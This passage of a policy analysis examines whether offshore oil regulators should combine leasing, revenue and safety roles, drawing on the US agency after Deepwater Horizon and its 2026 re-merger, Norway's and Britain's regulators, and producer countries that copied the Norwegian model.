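President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate the disaster. According to Carrigan, it concluded that combining regulation with the promotion of production had made it hard for the agency to develop a common purpose. One of the commission's co-chairmen called the agency "certainly outgunned and possibly captured". The commission also gave many examples of weak regulation, such as important standards that the agency had left voluntary. In 1991 the agency began discussing with the industry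 whether companies should have formal systems for managing safety, but the resulting standard became compulsory only in 2010, after the break-up had begun.

Interior's inspector general also documented plain misconduct in two sets of reports. The first, in 2008, concerned a programme in the revenue division that accepted royalties as oil and gas and sold the fuel on the open market. Nine employees had taken gifts from the industry, including meals, trips and golf, and two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. The programme was the agency's most commercial work, since its staff were in effect oil traders who did business with the companies that owed the government money.

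The second report, in May 2010, was about inspectors. Staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, one of five that oversaw drilling in the Gulf, had accepted lunches, tickets to sports events, and hunting and fishing trips. The practice had stopped in 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had once worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had known the companies' people all their lives. Regulatory capture of this kind, through friendship and background, could also happen in an agency whose only job was safety.

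Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up on 19 May 2010, saying the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The revenue staff moved almost intact to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue that October. Separating leasing from safety took another year because the two shared so many procedures. In October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspection.

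### Did revenue corrupt safety?

Many critics argued that an agency that collects revenue will go easy on drillers, because strict inspection slows production and so reduces revenue. Carrigan found little sign of this. Inspectors on the Gulf coast had few dealings with accountants in Colorado. The offshore staff often failed even to pass on corrected production figures, which the accountants needed to check that companies had paid the right royalties.

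Congress's auditors constantly criticized the agency's revenue work, which should have gone well if the agency had been sacrificing safety to revenue. From 1986 to 2009, revenue work was the main subject of 34 of their reports and offshore energy of seven. According to *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* in The Regulatory Review, Carrigan told a seminar the year after the spill that the worst misconduct had also occurred in the revenue division. That is true of the 2008 cases, but the Lake Charles staff worked on the regulatory side.

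Critics also objected to the agency keeping part of the rent it charged oil companies. But Congress set the amount in advance, and the money came only from leases that were not yet producing, so an agency that wanted to protect this income had a reason to delay drilling permits.

Between 1983 and 1997 Congress cut the offshore division's budget by 38 per cent after inflation, and the budget of its safety programme by 24 per cent. The offshore staff fell from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue staff grew from 466 to 691. Congress could see that royalties were being lost, and it funded the work of finding them. When a House committee summoned the agency over royalty problems, the revenue division's budget grew by about 9 million dollars a year more than the offshore division's in that year and the next. In other years there was no reliable difference.

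Carrigan takes these figures as a sign that the two divisions competed for money, contrary to the charge that they conspired to raise it. But a revenue role can harm a safety role by competing with it for money, even if no inspector ever thinks about royalties. Separate offices protected the inspectors' judgement but not their budget. Congress could also have moved money between two separate agencies, but the director of a safety agency would have had no other budget to defend.

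### Leasing, safety and the push to drill

The stronger case for goal conflict concerns leasing and safety, which the same division handled. Carrigan accepts that the conditions for conflict existed there. After the spill, some of the agency's scientists said that managers had routinely overruled them when their studies found environmental risks in areas the agency meant to lease. But an agency with two conflicting aims could in principle neglect either of them, so the conflict alone can't explain why this agency neglected safety. Carrigan argues that it did so because politicians and the public wanted the oil.

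Presidents and Congress changed their aims for offshore drilling over the agency's lifetime. In 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, President George H. W. Bush banned drilling along much of the coast. In 1995 Congress cut royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, although the technology to do so safely did not yet exist, according to the national commission. Record lease sales followed. In 2006 Congress ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf within a year, including 5.8 million that had been off limits. In 2008 President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban almost everywhere.

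Congressional hearings on offshore regulation also became rarer. In the agency's first 13 years, its officials testified at 21 hearings that dealt substantially with the subject. In the next 15 years they testified at only one. From 1996 to 2009 the budgets for leasing and for estimating oil deposits grew by about 3.7 per cent a year, while the safety budget grew by 2.3 per cent. In 1991 Gallup found that almost four times as many Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth as put growth first. By early 2010 slightly more put growth first. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

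The push into deep water also changed which companies inspectors focused on. Smaller companies were moving into the Gulf, and the agency thought they were more likely to have accidents, so it concentrated its shrinking resources on them. It relaxed its oversight of the large companies it knew well and worked with them to write standards for deep water. Carrigan considers this a reasonable choice given the evidence the agency had at the time. But the disaster happened at a deep-water well run by BP, one of the largest companies in the business.

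Carrigan concludes that a separate safety agency would have faced the same presidents, Congress and voters, and might have behaved no differently. If it had resisted, critics would have called it a rogue agency. In the model's terms, the Minerals Management Service may have understood the politicians perfectly well.

The evidence shows that political pressure was strong, but not how a separate safety agency would have responded to it, because the United States did not have one. Carrigan concedes that a split could help if it shielded officials from that pressure, and there is some reason to think a split would. A single-purpose agency still depends on Congress for money, but it has to make any concession on safety in its own name. In the combined agency, the director who would have had to warn Congress about deep-water drilling was also responsible for selling the leases.

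### Leasing and safety together again

On 3 April 2026, the Interior Department announced that it would reunite leasing and safety, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July. The new agency takes over all the work of the two bureaus that had replaced the old agency offshore. The revenue office remains separate.

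The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives several reasons. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and they had to spend effort coordinating with each other. Their regional offices already shared locations in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. The order notes that the safety rules Interior adopted after the disaster, on well control, blowout preventers and safety management, remain in force. It also says that reviews of the disaster blamed operational failures by companies rather than the structure of the old agency.

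The complaint about duplication is credible. In its July 2010 plan for the split, Interior itself warned that leasing and safety were tightly connected and would still need close coordination afterwards. Carrigan predicted that dividing them might bring back the turf wars of the 1970s. But the order doesn't estimate what the duplication cost or what the merger will save.

The argument about the causes of the disaster is weaker. Regulators don't drill wells, so companies' mistakes will be the immediate cause of almost any blowout. A safety agency exists to catch those mistakes, and the national commission found many faults in how this one did so.

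Interior's choice of what to keep separate also does not fit well with Carrigan's findings. The order keeps revenue separate to avoid conflicts of interest, although the evidence that revenue collection corrupted inspection was thin. It merges leasing with safety, where the risk of conflict was greater. The gain from coordination is greater there too, so the merger makes sense only if that gain outweighs the risk. The order reduces the chance of that by tying the merger to the administration's policy of "energy dominance", which gives the new agency's staff good reason to expect that their superiors will notice production before safety.

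Critics of the merger include Democrats and environmental groups. A document published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee raises concerns that Interior is "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. Stevenson reported similar warnings from people who had investigated the industry's regulation at the time of the disaster. The critics' case is strongest on leasing, since revenue will still be kept separate.

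Reliable safety data from before and after 2011 would help to settle the matter, but the order gives no rates of deaths, injuries or spills for either period. It gives only the number of inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, about 11,980, or roughly nine for every structure offshore. That figure measures effort, and inspectors can visit often and still miss important problems. Even a clear fall in accidents since 2011 would be hard to credit to the split, because Interior also tightened its rules after the disaster. A period with few accidents would not prove that the split was unnecessary either, since the old agency had a good record on spills until its last year.

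How far the merger removes the firewall depends on decisions inside the new agency. The order gives the agency's director nine months, until April 2027, to settle the structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. The director must also expand and modernise the inspection programme and report on the results by July 2027. The order doesn't require that inspectors have their own chief and budget, or the power to stop work without asking the leasing staff. With those protections, much of the separation could survive within one agency, as it did for the old agency's accountants.

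## Safety regulators in the North Sea

Norway kept the equivalents of leasing and safety regulation together for more than thirty years, whereas critics of the American merger want those jobs in different agencies. In 1972 Norway separated the state's regulators from its oil company, but it left the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate in charge of both resource management and safety. The directorate advised the government on how to get the most from a field and also inspected the platforms on it.

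Norway began by giving different ministers responsibility for resources and safety. In 1979, a year after creating a Ministry of Oil and Energy, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the labour ministry (Lindøe and Olsen, 2009, *Conflicting goals and mixed roles in risk regulation*). From then on, the directorate answered to the oil ministry on resources and to the labour ministry on safety.

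| Period | Regulator of resources and safety | Minister responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1979 | One directorate | Industry, then oil and energy |
| 1979–2003 | One directorate | Labour |
| 2004–2023 | Two agencies | Labour |
| Since July 2023 | Two agencies | Petroleum (now energy) |

### After the Alexander L. Kielland

On 27 March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 people. Several agencies supervised such platforms. Officials had treated floating rigs as a kind of ship, so the Maritime Authority inspected them, while the directorate at first supervised only the petroleum work on board. The Coastal Administration checked markings and signals, and the civil aviation authority checked helicopter decks. Each agency acted independently, according to Havtil, the present safety regulator.

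In 1985, a new Petroleum Act gave the directorate formal authority over most of these areas and made the other agencies its technical advisers. The pollution, health and radiation authorities kept their own powers, and the directorate could coordinate their work but not overrule them. Companies welcomed having a single authority to deal with, and the state avoided paying twice for the same expertise.

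This reform closed gaps between safety agencies, but the directorate kept its other job of managing oil resources. Norway therefore responded to its worst offshore disaster by strengthening an agency that combined the two roles.

Afterwards the directorate also moved slowly away from detailed rules, which had needed extensive official checking, according to Havtil's *Turning point for safety work*. From 1981 companies had to find and correct their own hazards under a system called "internal control", and inspectors increasingly examined how well they did so. Most rules now set a result and leave the method open, as the Norwegian Government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* explains. A company that follows the recommended industry standards can normally assume that it has complied, but one that chooses another method has to document that it meets the requirement. Lindøe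 and Olsen add that the system relied on strict labour law, strong unions and a large network of workers' safety representatives.

Systematic measurement of risk came much later. The oil industry went through major restructuring in the late 1990s, and companies, unions and officials wanted to know how this was affecting safety. In 1999 they began an annual study. Deaths are too rare to show whether danger is rising from one year to the next, so the study counts near-misses, such as gas leaks, loss of control over a well, and ships on course to hit a platform. Analysts weight each one by its potential to kill, add up the weights and divide by the hours worked. Companies also report how often safety equipment fails in tests, and every other year workers fill in a questionnaire.

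### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Britain moved responsibility for safety out of its Department of Energy after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. The department was responsible for both production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to the trade news site Energy Voice.

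In 1980 a majority of the Burgoyne committee, which a Labour government had set up, concluded that on balance responsibility for safety should stay with the department, and the Conservative government agreed. An MP reminded the Commons of this in December 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

By then the government had a new report from Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha. He published 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990, and ministers accepted them all immediately. The main one, according to Barrell (1992), was that a single body should regulate offshore safety. This body would be a separate division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and would have its own specialist inspectors.

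Cullen's criticisms of the Department of Energy, as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal (1990), were about its competence and methods. He said its inspections had failed to reveal "clear cut and readily ascertainable deficiencies", and that it had too few inspectors and gave them inadequate guidance. He also doubted whether its type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety.

A safety-only agency can have all these faults too. A department that also wants production may be more likely to neglect its inspectorate, as critics said of the American agency, but understaffing alone does not prove this. Cullen favoured the move only "on balance", the phrase the Burgoyne majority had used for the opposite conclusion. Cullen's later inquiry investigated a disaster, which is a good reason to give it more weight, but its conclusion was less firm than the change of agency might suggest.

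### How a safety case works

The move to the HSE came with a new way of regulating. Under regulations that took effect on 31 May 1993, the operator of an offshore installation must write a safety case. In it, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how serious each event would be, describes the equipment and procedures that would prevent or contain it, and explains how managers will keep these measures working. The HSE's specialists examine the safety case, and the installation may not operate until they have accepted it.

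Under a prescriptive rule on gas leaks from pumps, an inspector might check that the operator had fitted an approved detector within a set distance. In a safety case, the operator has to show how soon the crew would learn of a leak, which valves would cut off the gas, what would keep a fire away from the living quarters, and how people would escape. An operator that wanted fewer detectors would have to show that its other precautions made up for the reduction.

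The burden of proof falls on the operator. Mansfield (1992) described operators under the new regime as "self-regulating", with goal-setting rules gradually supplementing the older, prescriptive ones. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons in March 1991 that safety had always been the operators' responsibility and that Cullen did not expect a regulator to take it over (Hansard, 1991).

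Safety cases and Norway's internal control share a weakness. The operator knows its installation far better than any official does, and a well-written document can describe procedures that nobody on board follows. The regulator still has to send people to check the document against what happens on the platform, and this requires the kind of staff the Department of Energy had lacked.

Britain changed the agency, the staffing and the method at almost the same time. Any later improvement could be due to any or all of them, so the British record can't show how much the separation itself contributed.

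### Norway divides its directorate

Norway split its directorate without a new disaster to prompt it. At the end of 2002 the government decided to make the safety side a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority. In the white paper behind the decision, the government conceded that the directorate's two roles had not caused problems in any individual case, but argued on principle that the legitimacy of safety decisions should be beyond dispute. Oil companies, unions and the directorate itself all opposed the split. The unions' opposition is the most telling, because a lenient inspectorate would have put their members at risk.

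Lindøe and Olsen had been part of a team that evaluated the directorate's reorganisation. They interviewed officials and industry representatives, met regularly with a panel of 12 employees, and discussed their findings with managers and unions. By 2001 the directorate had replaced its departments with small, largely self-managing teams, partly to bring its safety and resource staff closer together. The official view was that safety and resource work helped each other, and the chief executive wrote that good safety increased revenue.

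The evaluators found no open conflict between the jobs, but found that staff seldom discussed the trade-offs, which the new structure had passed down to teams or even individuals. To start a discussion, the evaluators compared the directorate to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. Some staff were angry, and one complained that the comparison had given politicians an excuse for splitting the agency. The chief executive thought the comparison apt but argued that reorganising could not remove the dilemma, only change the level at which people dealt with it.

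These findings support the opponents of the split, since nobody could name a case in which safety had been compromised for the sake of oil production. They also show that such a case would be hard to find, because an engineer who quietly gives way on a safety point to help a field's economics may leave no record.

On 1 January 2004 the new authority took over what was essentially the old safety division, under the same labour ministry as before. Both agencies kept value creation and safety among their official aims, but in a different order. Lindøe and Olsen judge the separation of roles reasonable. The resource staff had worked almost as the petroleum ministry's in-house technical department, while the safety staff were inspectors who had to apply the rules independently. The conflict between the two aims remained, because any state that wants oil has to decide how much risk to accept for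 it. The split also gave the two agencies, which had different cultures, less reason to share their expertise.

### One minister again

On 1 July 2023 Jonas Gahr Støre's government moved the safety authority from the labour minister to the petroleum minister, mainly for security reasons. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it wanted a single ministry to handle safety and protection against attack in the petroleum sector. According to Havtil, the government also cited the principle that one minister should be answerable for a whole sector. The principle of "one issue – one agency" had guided the split twenty years earlier.

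The authority kept all its powers. Its director general, Anne Myhrvold, said it would continue to work as before, and the government proposed an extra 3.5 million kroner for safety work in the ministry.

The transfer changed how ministers handle disagreements between safety and production. Previously, the petroleum ministry had to obtain a safety assessment from the labour ministry before awarding a licence or approving a development plan, so a serious objection would have come from another cabinet minister. Now one minister receives both the case for developing a field and the concerns about its safety, and can decide without involving another minister.

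When the government announced the transfer, the petroleum minister, Terje Aasland, promised both world-leading safety and reliable deliveries of oil and gas to Europe. He may well manage both, but if they conflict, no other minister now has offshore safety as a main responsibility. There is no sign so far that the change has weakened supervision, but two full years of figures would be unlikely to show it.

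### A separate regulator that trusted too much

Norway's safety regulator received its sharpest criticism in the years when the country separated safety most completely, with its own agency and its own minister. The Office of the Auditor General (2019), led by Per-Kristian Foss, a longtime critic of Statoil, examined the authority's work, mainly from 2013 to 2017. It studied the Goliat oil platform, an incident on the drilling rig Songa Endurance, and two plants on land, Nyhamna and Mongstad. It found that the authority generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well, but that its supervision had limited effect on the companies' safety work in these cases.

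Goliat, a platform operated by the Italian company Eni, was the worst case. Inspectors repeatedly found the same faults there between 2012 and 2017, including poor control of equipment that could ignite gas. The authority still allowed Eni to start up the platform in January 2016, on condition that it met specific requirements and finished the remaining work. The authority relied on a presentation at a meeting and didn't check whether Eni had met these conditions.

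Equinor, a partner in the field, had reviewed the platform and found great uncertainty about the work still needed on ignition sources. Its report became available after the authority had given consent, and the authority never asked for it. Eni claimed to have corrected serious faults when it had not. The authority stopped production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system.

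At Mongstad, the authority knew about repeated gas leaks and overdue maintenance. In 2016 it examined Equinor's management system but not the condition of the plant, and a serious leak occurred later that year. In the Songa Endurance case, the auditors traced five serious incidents at Equinor's operations from 2004 to 2016 to many of the same causes. After three of them, the authority ordered the company to work out why earlier remedies had failed. Equinor's investigation of the 2016 incident found that financial concerns had come before safety. The authority could fine companies but never did, and it suspended operations only once in the period.

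Equinor featured in three of the four cases, about what one would expect given that it was responsible for over 70 per cent of Norwegian petroleum activity. The count is therefore little evidence that the regulator went easy on the state's own company, and the regulator was about as patient with Eni at Goliat. The auditors blamed the authority's trust in companies' assurances, whoever owned the company.

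The labour minister, Anniken Hauglie, replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent the authority's work as a whole. The auditors said that they had chosen the cases because they needed close attention, and that the authority had supervised them more closely than usual. The cases therefore show that supervision failed even where it was closer than usual, though not how often it fails overall.

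Myhrvold rejected the charge of naivety in Havtil's *Honestly speaking*, arguing that the companies own the risk and that the model depends on being able to trust them. She promised to demand better documentation and to verify repairs where necessary. Haugen, Bye and colleagues later interviewed more than 50 industry representatives and reviewed many inspection reports for an evaluation by the consultancy Safetec. They concluded that the authority had changed in the way the government expected and that the changes had affected the industry. Safetec also helps the authority compile its annual risk study, so it is less independent of the authority than the Auditor General is.

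Having separate agencies and ministers removed one motive for leniency, but the safety authority still depended on companies for its information, as the petroleum ministry had once depended on Statoil.

### What the accident figures show

Havtil's latest risk study (2026) found that nobody died in accidents on the Norwegian shelf in 2025. Near-misses that could have become major accidents, excluding those with helicopters, fell from a peak of 120 in 2002 to 32. Most of that fall came before 2013, and the number has been stable since. Companies reported 23 serious injuries, or 0.53 per million hours worked. The Petroleum Safety Authority's *Annual Report 2013* gave a rate of 0.48 for that year, so serious injuries were no rarer in 2025 than in 2013.

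Maintenance is the clearest warning sign. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025 to its highest level since 2015, although the safety-critical part fell somewhat. Valves that release gas in an emergency failed 1.4 per cent of tests, against an industry norm of 1 per cent. More than 40 per cent of workers believe poor maintenance has made their workplace less safe, according to Havtil's summary of the survey. Onshore, a worker died at Mongstad in September 2025.

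Havtil also calls Norwegian safety high by international standards, but its summary gives no foreign figures. In a 2013 report, it pointed out that official inquiries after the Deepwater Horizon disaster had described Norway and other North Sea countries as pioneers. This is expert opinion, quoted by Havtil in its own favour. Deaths per hour worked in Norwegian and American waters would be better evidence, if both countries counted deaths and hours in the same way. For example, Havtil reports no major accident on a Norwegian installation since 1990, but it lists separately the helicopter accidents of 1997 and 2016, which killed people travelling to or from work offshore.

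### Why the cause is hard to prove

The steep fall in near-misses in the decade after the split may not be due to separation, because it began from a peak in 2002, before the new authority existed. The annual risk study had started in 1999, and in 2001 the petroleum, pollution and health regulators had replaced their separate rules with joint ones. Nobody can tell how much each reform contributed, or how much the companies would have improved anyway. The combined directorate was also in charge for more than a third of the time since the last major accident on an installation.

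As in the United States, a long period without a disaster is weak evidence of how well the regulator works. In an example with invented numbers, a disaster on Kielland's scale happens on average once in 30 years if the split made no difference, and once in 60 years if it halved the risk. The chance of no such disaster in the 22 years from 2004 to 2025 would be about 48 per cent in the first case and 69 per cent in the second. A clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the split halved the risk as it is if the split made no difference. A single disaster in that time would not have proved that the split had failed, either.

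People can also disagree for decades about one accident. In June 2019, 39 years after the Kielland capsized, the Storting instructed the Office of the Auditor General to investigate the case again.

The safety authority acknowledged in its 2013 report that "no known quantitative methods" could determine the overall effect of its work. The Auditor General criticised the labour ministry for relying largely on what companies told the authority at annual meetings. Hauglie agreed that this was inadequate but noted that the effects of supervision are hard to measure.

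The auditors checked whether the company had corrected faults that inspectors had already found, which was more informative than counting accidents. A regulator can do this on every platform each year without waiting for a disaster. It could also compare the results before and after a change of minister, which would test the 2023 transfer much better than the number of deaths.

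## What happened when other countries copied Norway

Many poorer oil producers, usually on the advice of aid agencies, have copied Norway's division of roles without having its experienced officials or competitive politics. Their results are a better test of the design itself than Norway's.

Countries that copied Norway adopted a stricter separation of functions than Norway's own. By 2012, development agencies recommended separation almost as a matter of course (Heller and Marcel 2012, *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*). In the standard version, an independent agency awards licences and monitors the companies, the ministry makes policy, and the national oil company only does business. In Norway, the ministry awards licences and approves field plans, on the advice of a directorate that takes instructions from it.

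Sierra Leone passed an oil law in 2011 that resembled Norwegian practice fairly closely. The ministry kept the power to award licences and approve work plans, and a new directorate advised it. Heller and Marcel were unsure whether this would amount to real separation. Aid agencies were in effect urging some of the world's poorest states to create regulators more independent than Norway's. Norway itself had run its oil from a ministry for several years before it created its directorate and Statoil.

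### Capacity and political competition

*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries that had organised their oil sectors in very different ways. It concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the roles. Separation worked where the state had high institutional capacity and politicians faced strong competition for power.

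The two conditions plausibly matter for different reasons. A regulator needs capable staff to tell whether a company's figures are sound. It also needs allies when the company goes over its head, as Statoil did, and an opposition party that hopes to govern has a reason to take the regulator's side. Where a leader has no serious rival, one body can often perform all three roles adequately, perhaps because everyone in it answers to the same person. Thurber and colleagues warn that this arrangement may not survive political change.

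| | Strong political competition | Weak political competition |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Norway: separating the roles works | Malaysia: one body can hold all the roles, as long as the politics stay the same |
| **Low capacity** | Nigeria: no single body can control the sector, and separation is hard to carry out | Angola: better to combine the roles until capacity has grown |

Norway is the model for the study. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version with eight countries, names Nigeria as the example of strong competition with low capacity. On Heller and Marcel's account, Malaysia and Angola fit the other two combinations of competition and capacity. Malaysia had a fairly weak administration in 1974, but it built effective state institutions while Petronas was its oil company, regulator and policymaker.

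Countries like Nigeria are the hardest to reform because rival groups can stop any one body from running the sector, and the state has too few capable people to run three separate bodies. The earlier version advised reformers in such countries to set redesign aside for a while and look for small, lasting improvements in skills.

A later comparison, *Reforming National Oil Companies* (Heller, Mahdavi and Schreuder, 2014), also found no simple link between a company's roles and its results. It rated how well 12 national oil companies had met their governments' technical and economic goals. Two of the five companies that also regulated the industry rated high, as did three of the seven that did not. The samples are tiny, but if combining the roles severely damaged output, the effect would probably be visible even in samples this small.

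### Producers that started with very little

Heller, then at the Revenue Watch Institute, and Marcel, of the London think tank Chatham House, focused on weak states. They scored each country from one to five on its administration, the education of its people and its knowledge of the oil business, and classed it as low-capacity if it scored one or two on at least two of these. They described 12 cases in detail and added a few historical ones for comparison.

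They also gave each country two marks out of five for success. The technical and economic mark covered efficient production or exploration, a fair share of revenue for the state, and effective monitoring of companies. The accountability mark covered clear roles, audited figures, real control over officials, and regular reports to parliament and the public. Averaging their marks by type of arrangement gives this result:

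| Main regulator | Cases | Accountability | Technical and economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| National oil company | 6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Separate agency | 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Ministry | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Separation appears to improve accountability but weaken performance, though most of the lead in accountability comes from Indonesia and Algeria, which separated the roles after long experience as producers. Among the six countries that started with almost no knowledge of the oil business, Angola, Ghana and Liberia gave the main regulatory role to a national oil company, while Mozambique, São Tomé and Príncipe and Timor-Leste gave it to a separate agency. Both groups average 2.7 for accountability, and the company-led group scores higher on technical and economic results, 3.3 to 2.7. With three countries in each group, changing a single mark would alter the comparison.

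Heller and Marcel drew five propositions from their cases:

1. Low-capacity countries have done better technically and economically when they concentrated people and money in the national oil company. A state company can usually set its own pay and hiring rules, so it can attract engineers whom the civil service can't. Angola's state was among the weakest in the world when it gave Sonangol its powers, yet its oil sector scored four out of five.
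2. Too much concentration makes accountability worse. Separation can improve it, but many attempts never take root.
3. A weak state that separates the roles may need foreign help to stand in for the administration it lacks. Norway began helping Mozambique in 1983 and Timor-Leste in 2002, and both built working regulators. São Tomé and Príncipe got a Norwegian project that lasted from 2008 to 2009, and its technical and economic score was one.
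4. The order of reforms matters. A country can combine the roles at first and divide them later, provided that other public bodies have by then become strong enough to check the company.
5. Leaving everything to a ministry takes the least effort, and it seldom works where administration is weak. In Sierra Leone before the new law, the oil unit reported only to the president, who had no time to supervise it, according to a geologist who worked there.

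The evidence that long programmes of foreign help lead to better results is not conclusive. Norway also advised Angola, and its aid agency, Norad, judged that the effort had failed because the petroleum ministry was not committed to it. Donors tend to stay where a government wants them, so a government's willingness may explain both the length of a programme and its results.

Separation had drawbacks even in Mozambique, which did best of the three new producers that tried it. The regulator could offer its staff bonuses, but the national oil company, ENH, could not. ENH also lacked the money to pay for its own stakes in the fields, and Heller and Marcel thought it had little influence left.

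### Five African countries after the reforms

Ghana and Uganda were both moving towards separation in 2012, and Heller and Marcel expected them to be useful test cases. Hickey and Mohan's *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers* (2021), a paper for the OECD, followed both countries, along with Kenya, Mozambique and Tanzania, from 2006 to 2019. Their teams interviewed 30 to 50 people in each country, including officials, oil company staff, aid workers and campaigners, then rated the capacity of each body as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or present (1).

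| Country | Policy body | Regulator | National oil company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mozambique | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tanzania | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uganda | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hickey and Mohan concluded that the reforms had so far been as likely to undermine these countries' capacity to govern oil as to improve it. The policy bodies did worst. Regulators did better, partly because donors gave them the most attention and gave national oil companies very little direct support.

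Ghana and Uganda had gone furthest in adopting the Norwegian Model. Ghana ended up with a capable national oil company and Uganda with a capable regulator, but both countries had built these strengths before the reforms. Ghana's state company, GNPC, had run the sector since the 1980s. Uganda had long concentrated on building up one department of its energy ministry, whose staff the Norwegian government helped to train, and the new regulator grew out of that department. The reforms mostly helped where there was already what Hickey and Mohan call a "pocket of effectiveness", a public body that does its job in a state where most don't.

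A change of government can weaken even a strong body. Ghana's national oil company, GNPC, declined under one party between 2001 and 2008, recovered when the rival party returned to office in 2009, and lost much of its capacity again after the 2017 change of government. The party that favoured GNPC had close ties to its managers, while the other preferred private companies. Thurber and colleagues treat political competition as a condition for successful separation, but in Ghana it also repeatedly disrupted one of the bodies.

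Mozambique looks worse in this study than it did in 2012, when Heller and Marcel gave it four out of five on technical and economic results. Its regulator handled licensing well enough to reassure foreign investors, but was weaker at checking their costs. Members of the ruling elite captured most of the income from ENH, the national oil company, before it reached the treasury. The two studies asked different questions, so the worse verdict may reflect differences in scoring as much as conditions in Mozambique.

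Hickey and Mohan acknowledge that their scores are partly subjective and that they had no unreformed country for comparison, since all five countries adopted most of the model to some extent. Kenya and Uganda had also not yet reached full production. Both countries' national oil companies scored zero, but Uganda's was new and had little to do, while Kenya's was a capable company that politicians had pushed aside.

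### How a copy goes wrong

A shortage of experts is the simplest reason. Suppose a country has 30 people who understand oil. It can put them all in one office or put ten in each of three offices. Ten may be too few to read geological data, negotiate contracts and check a foreign company's costs, so all three bodies may end up depending on the company for answers. A Norwegian aid official in Kenya insisted on separating the roles but conceded that the pool of skilled people was "too small to be building up too many parallel entities".

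The new bodies then compete with the old ones for staff. Reformers usually set up a regulator outside the ordinary civil service so that it can pay enough to attract good people, and the nearest place to recruit them is the ministry. In Uganda the ministry's policy department lost most of its best-trained staff to the new regulator and the new oil company. The country now had an agency that could stand up to foreign oil companies, but it had lost much of its ability to set its own policy towards them.

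New bodies also create new jobs, budgets and permits for politicians to fight over. This was clearest in Kenya, where the president's and deputy president's factions of the ruling coalition had influence over different energy bodies. The deputy president's side controlled the energy regulator, which on paper gained authority over oil. The president refused to fund that work, and a new petroleum ministry lacked clear power over either the regulator or the national oil company. In Nigeria, Heller and Marcel found that when separate regulators had any influence, they mostly added another place to pay a bribe.

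Separate government bodies need someone to coordinate them, but donors seldom paid for that. In Kenya, donors made coordination harder when the World Bank and Norway each drew up their own memorandum of understanding for the same proposed regulator. In Ghana, the 2011 law gave the national oil company, GNPC, six months to stop advising on regulation, but the company resisted and kept control of the data and some other functions. The regulator therefore had to ask GNPC for data, which limited its power to regulate.

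An adviser's commercial interests can also undermine trust in its advice. Some Tanzanian officials distrusted Norway's advice because Statoil had a financial interest in Tanzanian gas. Norway recommended keeping regulation separate from business, but it was combining its own aid with business.

### Angola, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico since

Four larger producers have changed their arrangements, or seen them fail, since the first of these comparisons.

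In **Angola**, Sonangol held every role in practice. It awarded contracts, supervised foreign operators and shaped policy, but left drilling to others for its first few decades. It bargained hard over costs and kept investment coming through a long civil war. But it answered almost entirely to the president's office. Heller and colleagues report that the International Monetary Fund found more than $31 billion missing from the ordinary state accounts for 2007 to 2010, about a quarter of a year's national income. Much of it turned out to be money that Sonangol had spent on the state's behalf or that had gone straight to servicing foreign loans.

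Heller and Marcel thought Angola was unlikely to take regulation away from Sonangol, because the company was so much stronger than any other public body. But in 2019 the government gave Sonangol's licensing and supervisory powers to a new national agency. President José Eduardo dos Santos had stepped down two years earlier, after 38 years in power. Thurber and colleagues had warned that an arrangement combining the roles under an unchallenged leader might not survive a political change. A new leader's decision to break up the old centre of power explains the timing better than sudden growth in the state's capacity.

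**Nigeria** tried independent regulators in three periods, beginning in 1971, but in each one the national oil company, NNPC, or people around the president kept the real power. An NNPC subsidiary did much of the regulating, even though a formal regulator existed. After more than a decade of failed bills, the Petroleum Industry Act became law in August 2021. It created two regulators, one for exploration and production and one for the rest of the industry, and turned NNPC into a company under ordinary company law. President Muhammadu Buhari, who signed it, was also the petroleum minister. The law is clearer than earlier ones, but Nigeria's earlier regulators also had legal powers and were too weak to use them.

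**Brazil** is the success story in Heller and Marcel's account. Petrobras had a monopoly from the 1950s, ran itself with little interference and became a world leader in deep-water drilling. Brazil created a separate regulator in 1997, by which time it was a democracy with a much stronger administration. In 2014, an investigation called Operation Car Wash began to show that construction firms had overcharged Petrobras for years and shared the proceeds with its executives and politicians.

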